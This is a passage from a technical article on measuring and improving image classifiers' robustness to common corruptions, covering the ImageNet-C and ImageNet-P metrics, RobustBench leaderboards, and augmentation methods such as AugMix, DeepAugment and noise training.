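The relative mCE is easiest to interpret when classifiers have similar clean errors, and it can mislead when those errors are very different. VGG-11, another standard network, gets about 60.7% of the JPEG-compressed pictures wrong, the same as AlexNet. But its clean error is only 31.0%, so compression raises its error by 29.7 points, compared with 17.2 for AlexNet. The ratio of these increases is about 173% (Hendrycks and Dietterich list 174, presumably from unrounded errors), which makes VGG-11 look much less robust to JPEG compression than AlexNet. Yet the two networks would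 work equally well for someone with only compressed pictures, and VGG-11 would work better for someone with a mixture of clean and compressed pictures.

### Flip probability

For the ImageNet-P sequences, let $d_{ij}$ be 1 if the prediction for frame $j$ of sequence $i$ differs from the prediction for the previous frame (or, in the noise sequences, for the clean first frame), and 0 if the two match. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip probability for one kind of change is

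$$\text{FP}(f)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}d_{ij}}{m(n-1)}$$

A classifier's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of its flip rates over the ten kinds of change.

ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, has a flip probability of 15.6% on the scaling sequences, in which the object slowly changes size. AlexNet's is 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate is $15.6/23.5\approx 0.66$, or 66%. ResNet-18 therefore changes its prediction about a third less often than AlexNet, but its result is still poor. A flip probability of 15.6% means that its prediction changes between four and five times, on average, over 31 frames of the same object.

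Hendrycks and Dietterich also compare the five most probable classes from frame to frame. Their top-5 distance adds up how many places each class moves, and stops counting once a class has left the top five. Swapping first and second place scores 2, and reversing the list scores 12. ResNet-18 averages 3.6 on the scaling sequences.

The two stability scores, both scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, can disagree. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, lowered VGG-19's mFR from 66.9 to 65.1 but raised its mean top-5 distance from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that batch normalisation made VGG-19 less stable, but only the top-5 distance supports this.

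### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich used these scores to examine whether networks had become more robust as they improved over several years. All the networks in the table were trained only on clean ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | mFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
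| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7 while the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the gains on corrupted pictures came mostly from better clean accuracy and that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed".

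The JPEG example is a reason to doubt this. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on every corruption, yet its relative CEs are 132 on JPEG compression and 146 on the elastic transform. AlexNet loses little accuracy on either, so the formula divides by a small number and exaggerates any difference. Without these two corruptions, ResNet-50's average would be 99.8. But the same effect favours ResNet-50 on brightness, where AlexNet loses the least accuracy and ResNet-50 scores 62. Averaging the rise in error over all 15 corruptions before dividing avoids the problem and hardly changes the result. ResNet-50 loses about 37 points and AlexNet about 35, a ratio of 1.05.

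The figure of 105 is a sound measure of percentage points lost, but it is less clear whether points lost are a good measure of robustness, because other reasonable measures give different answers. ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its correct answers when the images are corrupted, compared with 37% for AlexNet, so it looks clearly more robust by that measure. But corruption multiplies ResNet-50's error by about 2.6 and AlexNet's by only 1.8, which makes ResNet-50 look clearly less robust.

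The probit scale is probably the fairest of these measures because it accounts for the limits at 0% and 100%. It is also the scale on which Recht and colleagues found the most linear relationship between old and new test scores. AlexNet loses about 0.97 on this scale and ResNet-50 about 0.99. Hendrycks and Dietterich's conclusion therefore still holds, even though the relative CE is unreliable for single corruptions such as JPEG.

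It does not extend to the networks in the last three rows. ResNeXt-101 loses only about 0.78 on the probit scale. DenseNet-121 has a lower mCE than ResNet-50 despite a higher clean error, so better clean accuracy can't explain its lower mCE.

Models can rank differently on stability and on accuracy under corruption. VGG-19 has a lower mFR than ResNet-18 and a higher mCE, so its predictions change less often from frame to frame but are more often wrong on corrupted images.

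Training matters too, even when the design stays the same. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) reports an mCE of 68.0 and a relative mCE of 98.3 for a ResNet-50. Its clean accuracy was 80.1%, four points above the 2019 version's, so it was probably trained with a newer recipe.

### Scores that cannot be compared

Many published scores cover only part of the test. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5, following earlier papers on the same subject, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses nine corruptions at severity 3. Either choice can be reasonable within one study, but the results are weak evidence of how a classifier would rank on the full test. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy starting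 at severity 3, while shot noise did so only from severity 4. A test at severity 3 alone could therefore miss CLIP's weakness to shot noise.

Reporting accuracy at each severity is more informative, as long as readers remember that levels are not comparable between corruptions. Adjusting the levels with measures of image similarity does not make them fully comparable. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adjusts them this way for six simulated sensor and transmission faults, but at severity 5 these faults are still often harsher than the standard corruptions.

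Other papers average over too many corruptions. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) and *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* both use 19, including the four that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning. On ImageNet-C, including these four would lower AlexNet's average error from 78.9% to 78.1%. The difference is small, but some neighbouring entries in the rankings differ by less.

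Names cause larger errors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) calls the plain average error "mCE" and the plain rise in error "relative mCE". *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) also puts the label "mCE" on plain error rates, such as 0.459 for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), which tests networks on microscope images of tissue, defines "relative corruption error" as corrupted error divided by clean error. Applied to the ResNet-50 of 2019, these definitions give very different numbers:

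| Name | Calculation | ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---:|
| mCE, as Hendrycks and Dietterich define it | Errors divided by AlexNet's, then averaged | 76.7 |
| "mCE" in the 2021 framework | Plain average error | 61% |
| Relative mCE, as Hendrycks and Dietterich define it | Rises in error divided by AlexNet's, then averaged | 105 |
| "Relative mCE" in the 2021 framework | Average rise in error | 37 points |
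| "Relative corruption error" in the 2022 tissue study | Corrupted error divided by clean error | 2.6 |

The safest practice is to print the formula and report both kinds of average, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does. Few papers do this. Wang and colleagues collected published ImageNet-C results for 25 methods of making a ResNet-50 more robust. They list only an mCE for 15 methods, only a plain error rate for seven, and both for three.

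The factor of 0.789 helps to check such a collection. For the method PRIME, it converts an mCE of 57.5 to an error of 45.4%, and the survey lists 45%. For AFA, an mCE of 68 implies an error of about 53.7%, but the survey lists 46.2%. An accuracy of 46.2% would mean an error of 53.8%, so the survey probably recorded AFA's accuracy as its error. The survey lists an error of 70.3% for DDA, about ten points worse than an ordinary ResNet-50, although DDA is meant to improve accuracy on corrupted images. DDA was probably tested only at severity 5.

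The size of a claimed improvement also depends on the baseline. The usual mCE for a plain ResNet-50 is 76.7, but the benchmark's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, mentions a paper by Lopes and colleagues whose own ResNet-50 scored 80.6. Their method lowered the mCE to 74.3, an improvement of 6.3 points over their own network but only 2.4 over the usual baseline. The 6.3-point figure is fairer because it compares networks from the same laboratory.

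An unnecessary preprocessing step can change a ranking. RobustBench's program used to enlarge each ImageNet-C picture to 256×256 pixels and then cut out the central 224×224, as is common for ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-C pictures are already 224×224, so this discarded about 23% of each picture and resampled the rest, which probably softened the noise a little. Croce and colleagues removed the step in May 2022, and the top two ImageNet entries changed places.

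### Reading the RobustBench tables

RobustBench's package page uses the column name "robust accuracy" for accuracy under attack in its adversarial tables and for accuracy on corrupted images in its corruption tables. The standard Wide ResNet therefore has a robust accuracy of 0.00% in a CIFAR-10 adversarial table and 73.46% in a CIFAR-10 corruption table.

These are the top-scoring models in the corruption tables, with some ordinary networks for comparison. The last column is the corrupted error divided by the clean error.

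| Test set | Entry | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10-C | LRR CARD-Deck (1st) | 96.56 | 92.78 | 2.1 |
| | LRR (2nd) | 96.66 | 90.94 | 2.7 |
| | Standard Wide ResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 73.46 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C | LRR CARD-Deck (1st) | 79.93 | 71.08 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT Base (1st) | 81.38 | 67.55 | 1.7 |
| | DeiT Small (2nd) | 79.76 | 62.91 | 1.8 |
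| | Standard ResNet-50 | 76.72 | 39.48 | 2.6 |
| | AlexNet | 56.24 | 21.12 | 1.8 |

The standard Wide ResNet misclassifies 5.2% of the clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 26.5% of the corrupted ones, about five times the error rate. For the leader, which uses compressed networks, the error rate only about doubles. This ratio is useful for comparing the two models because their clean accuracies are close. It doesn't help in comparing AlexNet with DeiT Small, because both have a ratio of 1.8 even though DeiT Small gets three times as many corrupted pictures right.

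High clean accuracy does not guarantee high corrupted accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 table, a ResNet-18 trained with PRIME has an accuracy of 93.06% on clean photographs and 89.05% on corrupted ones. The standard Wide ResNet is more accurate than this model on clean photographs but far less accurate on corrupted ones.

Training methods are easier to judge when the entries compared have the same network design. DeiT Base is a vision transformer, a different kind of network from ResNet-50, so its 28-point lead over the standard ResNet-50 reflects both its design and its training. The best ResNet-50 in the table has a corrupted accuracy of 53.28%, and its 14-point gain over the standard version is a better guide to what training can do.

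The tables are also incomplete. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet corruption tables have no entries newer than 2022, and the page omits some models on the full leaderboard. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that run an optimisation while classifying, which rules out some forms of test-time adaptation. The top-ranked model is therefore only the best of those listed, and a newer one may well have beaten it.

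Small gaps between models in the ImageNet table are weak evidence that one model is better. Every clean accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.02%, which suggests that RobustBench tests on 5,000 photographs instead of the full 50,000. With 5,000 photographs, the 95% interval around a clean accuracy of 77% is about ±1.2 points. A paired test would be more precise, but it requires individual predictions, which the table does not give.

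A network can have good average accuracy across corruptions and still do very badly on one of them. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with fog at severity 5. The standard network classified 74.4% correctly. Three networks trained to resist adversarial attacks got only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%, although such training raises average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Losing 50 points on fog at every severity would lower a network's corrupted accuracy by only 3.3 points, which modest gains on the other 14 corruptions could offset. RobustBench publishes a file with separate CIFAR-10-C results for each corruption and severity, so anyone choosing one of its networks for a foggy site can check the fog results.

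## Training methods that raise corruption scores

The quickest way to raise a network's corruption score is to train it on the 15 test corruptions. The score would then be poor evidence of how well the network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on, so the ImageNet-C protocol limits what researchers may train on.

### The rule about training images

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, or to say so if they do, but otherwise let them use any images. They also allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, and ordinary cropping and mirroring, even though cropping overlaps with the ImageNet-P sequences in which the image slides.

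The rule follows from the early studies of blur and noise, in which training on one kind did little for the others.

Training on many corruptions at once generalizes better, but mostly to similar corruptions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks on all corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. Average accuracy over 13 such tests was 91.9%, compared with 76.4% for a network trained without corruptions. The largest gains were on noise and blur, which resembled some of the training corruptions. For example, accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4% when the training corruptions included speckle noise, while accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Training on just a few of the test corruptions can therefore inflate the results on several others.

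The exact list of training operations also matters. AutoAugment is a set of augmentation recipes that an automatic search selected for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with the test corruptions, and the remaining operations cut a Wide ResNet's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 22.7% to 13.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues removed colour, sharpness and Cutout as well as those two, and their Wide ResNet's error fell only from 26.9% to 23.9%. The extra removals may not explain the whole difference, because the two networks had different sizes and Yin and colleagues averaged over a non-standard list of 15 corruptions, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. A results table that lists only "AutoAugment" could refer to either version.

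### Larger networks, repainted photographs and cleaned-up inputs

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested several changes that needed no new kind of training, the simplest of which was using a larger network. DenseNet-161 had an mCE of 66.4, compared with 73.4 for the smaller DenseNet-121. Its relative mCE was also lower (84.6 against 92.8), so it lost less accuracy to corruption. CondenseNet, a network slimmed down for mobile devices, had an mCE of 80.8, and a slimmer version had 84.6.

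Corruption error also falls with network size in newer designs. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists mCEs of 84.7, 76.7 and 70.4 for ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers, and 60.9, 56.2 and 53.6 for the tiny, small and base versions of ConvNeXt, a design from 2022. ConvNeXt's clean accuracy rises only from 82.5% to 84.0% across those versions. A new training method therefore needs a baseline of the same size. Small networks can still do well with the right training, since compressed networks lead RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C table.

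Stylized ImageNet consists of ImageNet photographs that a program has repainted in the styles of other pictures, which makes texture a poor clue to the class. Training a ResNet-50 on both the ordinary and the repainted photographs lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 69.3. Hendrycks and colleagues started from a weaker baseline and lowered mCE by a similar amount, from 80.6 to 73.3, but their clean error rose from 23.9% to 27.2%. The ordinary photographs seem necessary. In Croce and colleagues' ImageNet table, a ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of picture classifies 45.76% of the corrupted pictures correctly, compared with 39.92% for one trained only on repainted pictures and 39.48% for the standard network.

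Filtering images before classifying them had mixed results. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried a filter that evens out contrast region by region, trained ResNet-50 on the filtered images for five more epochs, and lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. A denoising filter raised mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. It estimated the amount of noise in each image and was supposed to leave clean ones alone, but it probably removed fine detail from noise-free images, which reduced accuracy more than denoising the noisy ones improved it.

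Two other methods failed. Stability training, which teaches a network to give the same output for a noisy picture as for the clean one, raised the mCE at every setting tested, even though the training included noise. Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each picture improved clean accuracy, but the mCE improved no more than that gain would explain.

### AugMix

AugMix, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains on blends of altered copies of each photograph. With the default settings, it makes a blend as follows:

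1. Choose one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them one after another at random strengths. This sequence is a chain.
2. Do this three times, starting from the original photograph each time.
3. Average the three results pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. Average the outcome with the original photograph, using another random weight.

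In symbols, with mixing weights $w_i$ and a weight $m$ for the original photograph $x$,

$$x_{\text{mix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

The original image makes up half of the blend on average, but its share can be anything from 0 to 1. Blending helps because a long chain can distort a photograph until it no longer looks like its class. Averaging several chains still produces plenty of variety, and the result usually stays recognisable.

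AugMix also penalises the network for changing its mind. At each training step, the network classifies the original and two different blends, giving three sets of class probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $M$ is their average and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\text{KL}\left(p_i\,\|\,M\right)$$

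Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% on the original, 90% on the first blend and 60% on the second, and gives "dog" the rest. In $M$, the probability of "cat" is then 80%, and the average divergence is about 0.06. The average would be zero if the three sets of probabilities were identical, and it cannot exceed $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Training takes more computation because the network has to process three versions of every photograph.

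To keep AugMix's operations separate from the test corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues used no noise or blur and left out the same operations that they had dropped from their version of AutoAugment. Among the rival methods, Mixup averages two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another. This table gives their averages over four network designs.

| Training | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | Flip probability on CIFAR-10-P (%) |
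|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 4.3 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 4.9 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 5.2 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
| AutoAugment, reduced | 5.0 | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 | 2.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 1.6 |

AugMix more than halves the error on corrupted images and leaves the error on clean images about the same. Cutout and CutMix improve accuracy on clean images but slightly reduce it on corrupted ones, so an augmentation chosen for its clean accuracy can be a bad choice if the classifier will be used on corrupted images.

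Most of AugMix's benefit comes from the variety of its augmentations. On a Wide ResNet, training with a single random chain of augmentations per picture lowered the CIFAR-10-C error from 26.9% to 17.0%. The error fell to 14.7% with the consistency penalty added, 13.1% with blending added instead, and 11.2% with both. Blending further by combining AugMix with Mixup raised the error to 13.3%.

On ImageNet, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Against the usual baseline of 76.7, the improvement in mCE is 8.3 points instead of 12.2. The AugMix network trained for 180 epochs, apparently longer than the baseline, which may explain some of the improvement in clean error. Yang and colleagues trained their own AugMix network for 90 epochs and got a higher mCE of 72.8. They used PyTorch's ready-made modules, so they probably left out the consistency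 penalty. As with AutoAugment, results reported under the name AugMix can come from different training recipes.

### DeepAugment, PixMix and PRIME

DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), alters photographs with a neural network that takes in and returns pictures, such as one trained to sharpen or compress them. Random changes to the network's weights make it return distorted versions of the photographs, and the classifier trains on these. In the published pseudocode, the program has a 5% chance of drawing new random changes before each picture.

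DeepAugment gave ResNet-50 an mCE of 60.4, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.6. The two methods combine well because they help with different corruptions. DeepAugment alone reduces the plain ResNet-50's corruption errors for the three kinds of noise from 80–83 to 47–50, but reduces zoom blur only from 80 to 76. Adding AugMix lowers zoom blur from 76 to 61 and motion blur from 65 to 50. AugMix may have an unintended advantage here, since it averages shifted and rotated copies of a picture, and zoom blur averages enlarged ones.

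*PixMix* (2021) mixes training photographs with fractals and feature visualisations (images optimised to activate part of a network). These pictures have a complicated structure but are unrelated to the classes. In the paper's comparison with Cutout, Mixup and CutMix on five measures of robustness and uncertainty, only PixMix clearly improved on the baseline in all five.

*PRIME* (2021) starts from a mathematical model of corruptions and builds its augmentation from a few very different kinds of basic transformation. It tests the parts separately and concludes that this diversity is essential, that AugMix lacks it, and that mixing is crucial to both methods. The evidence that PRIME is better than AugMix depends on the test set. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10-C table, a ResNet-18 trained with PRIME has 89.05% accuracy and a ResNeXt trained with AugMix has 89.09%. On CIFAR-100-C, PRIME leads 68.28%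 to 65.14%.

These ImageNet-C results are for ResNet-50, and each paper's result is shown with that paper's own baseline. The PRIME figure comes from the survey of robustness methods discussed earlier and is shown with the usual baseline.

| Change to ResNet-50 | Baseline mCE | New mCE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Denoising filter | 76.7 | 82.1 |
| Contrast filter | 76.7 | 74.5 |
| Stylized ImageNet added | 76.7 | 69.3 |
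| AugMix | 80.6 | 68.4 |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 80.6 | 64.9 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 76.7 | 57.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 76.7 | 53.6 |

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that, to work well, an augmentation method must produce at least some pictures close to the original. In its tests on corrupted and adversarial pictures, every method with this property beat ordinary training overall. AugMix, which produces many such pictures, was among the best, while a style-transfer method that produced none did not help. This fits the results for Stylized ImageNet, which barely helped until the ordinary photographs were added back to the training set. The paper's argument does not explain why DeepAugment and AugMix help with different corruptions.

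### Training with noise

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) matched the best ImageNet-C result of the time for a ResNet-50 with a much simpler method. They added Gaussian and speckle noise to the training photographs and carefully tuned its strength. Training against noise chosen to harm the network as much as possible improved the result further.

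Training with noise reportedly also helps on corruptions the network has not seen. But Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, and shot and impulse noise are similar to it. A score for noise training should therefore come with a second average that leaves out these three.

Yin and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation went up to 0.10, the same as the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C. Training with noise raised the network's average accuracy on corrupted images from 77.3% to 82.9%. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 89.0% on the three kinds of noise tested, but only from 80.6% to 81.4% on the other 12 corruptions, where large losses on some offset most of the large gains on others.

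Their results for some of the corruptions appear below. The low-pass filter removes fine detail from every picture before the network receives it.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean pictures | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 76.2 |
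| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 70.7 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.1 |

Noise training raised accuracy on glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression by 10 to 24 points, but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast. The same thing happened on ImageNet, where it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6% and lowered it on fog from 57.2% to 47.4%.

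### Fine detail and broad patterns

Yin and colleagues explain these trade-offs in terms of image frequencies. An image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves form fine texture and sharp edges. Most of a photograph's energy is in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so it disturbs the high ones far more relative to the energy already there. Blur removes high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low ones.

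A network can classify photographs using either fine detail or broad patterns. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on pictures filtered to leave only high frequencies that people can hardly see, and it still got about 50% right. Training with noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend on broad patterns. It then performs well when noise or blur spoils the detail but worse when fog changes the broad patterns.

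To test this, they added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 test pictures. For a picture $X$, the altered picture is

$$X'=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of one frequency and direction, $v$ is its strength and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The networks with noise or adversarial training were far more accurate at high frequencies and slightly less accurate at the lowest ones. With random noise confined to the very lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two.

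The low-pass filter in the table gives more direct evidence. It prevents the network from using fine detail, and even with no noise in training, scores rise and fall on mostly the same corruptions as they do with noise training.

The account works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise built to have the same average mix of frequencies as fog. Accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although the training should have helped if frequencies were all that mattered. They suggest that a network learns to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because most of a photograph's energy is in the low ones. The training may also have failed because fog reduces a picture's own contrast, which adding random noise does not imitate.

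AutoAugment largely avoided this trade-off. It raised scores on every corruption tested except pixelation, probably because its varied operations do not push the network towards one range of frequencies. In the wave test, however, the AutoAugment network did worse than the standard one at some frequencies.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to fool it. It raises average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C slightly but lowers accuracy on clean images much more. In Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison, the corrupted error fell from 29.0% to 27.2%, while the clean error rose from 5.4% to 17.3%. Corruption lowers these networks' accuracy by only about ten points, so they look robust on a relative score, but mainly because their clean accuracy is so much lower.

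The frequency account explains why three adversarially trained networks in the RobustBench example did far worse than a standard one on the strongest fog. An attacker can fool a standard network with small, finely detailed changes, so adversarial training, like noise training, makes the network rely more on broad patterns, which fog alters.

Whether adversarial training looks useful depends on the score. In Yin and colleagues' table, it raises average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0% but worsens mCE from 100 to 108. Their mCE divides by the standard network's errors instead of AlexNet's. The standard network makes few errors on fog and brightness, so the increases there count heavily, giving corruption errors of about 273 for fog and 255 for brightness. The other 13 corruption errors average 84.

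RobustBench has adversarially trained networks with CIFAR-10-C accuracies from 76.8% to 88.2%, all above the standard network's 73.5%, though some are much larger or had extra training images. Gentler forms of adversarial training may be more useful as an addition to other methods. One of these, RLAT, raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 variant trained with AugMix, without the consistency penalty, from 86.60% to 88.53%. On ImageNet, even the average benefit is doubtful, since an adversarially trained Wide ResNet classifies only 36.09% of corrupted images correctly, less than the standard ResNet-50.

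Adversarial methods do more for stability. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, adversarial training halved the flip probability. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a 41% reduction on Tiny ImageNet-P with a related defence, even though attackers had already bypassed it.

### Changing the first layers

Two 2026 papers, by largely the same researchers, describe attempts to make a network more robust by changing its first layers. These layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that the network slides over the image to detect edges and textures.

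In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang and colleagues look for filters whose output stays similar when the image changes. Over five rounds early in training, they run clean and altered images through the first layer, score how similar the outputs are, and store the filters with the best score so far. They then keep the more stable half and replace the rest with copies of that half, mirrored horizontally, vertically or along the diagonal and with their input channels shuffled. The new first layer stays fixed while the rest of the network trains as usual. The selection takes about a third of a second per round, compared with 38 minutes for an epoch of ordinary training.

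This lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE from 72.8 to 68.1, so it provides a benefit beyond that of AugMix. Clean accuracy fell by slightly more than one point in both cases. The paper also lists a clean accuracy of 75.6% for ResNet-50, almost the same as the original 75.7%, but this requires a second, ordinary network and a rule for choosing between the two. The mCE of 72.4 comes from the single network, so it should not be paired with the 75.6% accuracy.

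Yang and colleagues chose this method's filters using pictures altered by contrast changes and noise, both of which are in the test. They also compared settings by their accuracy on ImageNet-C, although Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions for such comparisons. Choosing the filters with RandAugment, which applies random augmentations, worked nearly as well on a ResNet-18 (34.7% accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with 34.9% for contrast and noise and 32.9% for the baseline).

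Differences of this size are hard to interpret because results vary considerably between runs. Across eight random seeds, the ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of about one point. Yang and colleagues describe this variation as minimal. All eight runs beat the baseline, so the method probably helps, but one run per setting is not enough to rank settings that differ by half a point.

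Like noise training, the method lowers the error on some corruptions and raises it on others. On a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe, it lowered the mCE from 66.5 to 61.5, and about four fifths of the net gain came from the three kinds of noise and pixelation. The corruption error rose from 48.8 to 52.5 on fog and from 46.4 to 50.2 on brightness. The method probably discards filters that respond to fine detail, which would have the effect that Yin and colleagues describe.

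Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use two simpler methods in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*. They found that the first layers' outputs for clean and corrupted images are most similar early in training and diverge later. One method freezes these layers after a few epochs. The other resets them partway through training to an earlier saved copy, then lets them change only slowly. Freezing raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%. Both results are about the same as the 42.7% from *Suppress and Diversify*.

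With AugMix, freezing lowered the mCE from 71.7 to 70.8. This improvement could easily be chance, since it is smaller than the difference between the two papers' AugMix baselines (71.7 and 72.8). Resetting gave a more convincing improvement, to 68.9, but clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.1%. Both gains are modest next to DeepAugment's, though both methods add almost no overhead.

One result casts doubt on the explanation in the paper's title. When the first layers of a ResNet-18 were frozen at different epochs from 0 to 40, robustness was slightly better the earlier they were frozen. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves the layers at their random starting values. If that works as well as freezing them a few epochs later, the benefit may come from preventing the first layers from learning fragile detail, rather than from preserving anything robust that they learned early on.

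## Checking that the test corruptions are new to the model

The 15 test corruptions may not be new to the model even if they are left out of training, as Hendrycks and Dietterich ask. Some augmentations produce images that look like the test corruptions, and training sets collected from the web already include noisy, blurred and heavily compressed photographs.

### Augmentations that resemble corruptions

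Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each with one simple kind of augmentation other than blur, and tested them on motion blur. The networks trained with geometric operations, such as shifting the picture, did much better than an ordinary network, while colour operations brought no gain. The likely reason is that the researchers overlaid several altered copies of each picture, as AugMix does, which can look like blur. Checking only whether the list of operations included blur would have missed this similarity.

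To study the effect on a larger scale, they needed a number for how similar an augmentation is to a corruption. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation and used the output of its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes the class probabilities. If $\hat f(x)$ is that list for picture $x$, the effect of an alteration $t$ is the average change it causes over a sample of pictures:

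$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

Two alterations are similar if they change these numbers in a similar way, even if the programs behind them have nothing in common.

An augmentation scheme produces many different alterations, and comparing their average with the corruption turns out to be misleading. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the mixture fell, the average moved steadily away from the test corruption, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. A network evidently needs only a few similar examples. The minimal sample distance (MSD) therefore uses only the closest alteration in a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ from the augmentation scheme $p_a$:

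$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\left\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\rVert$$

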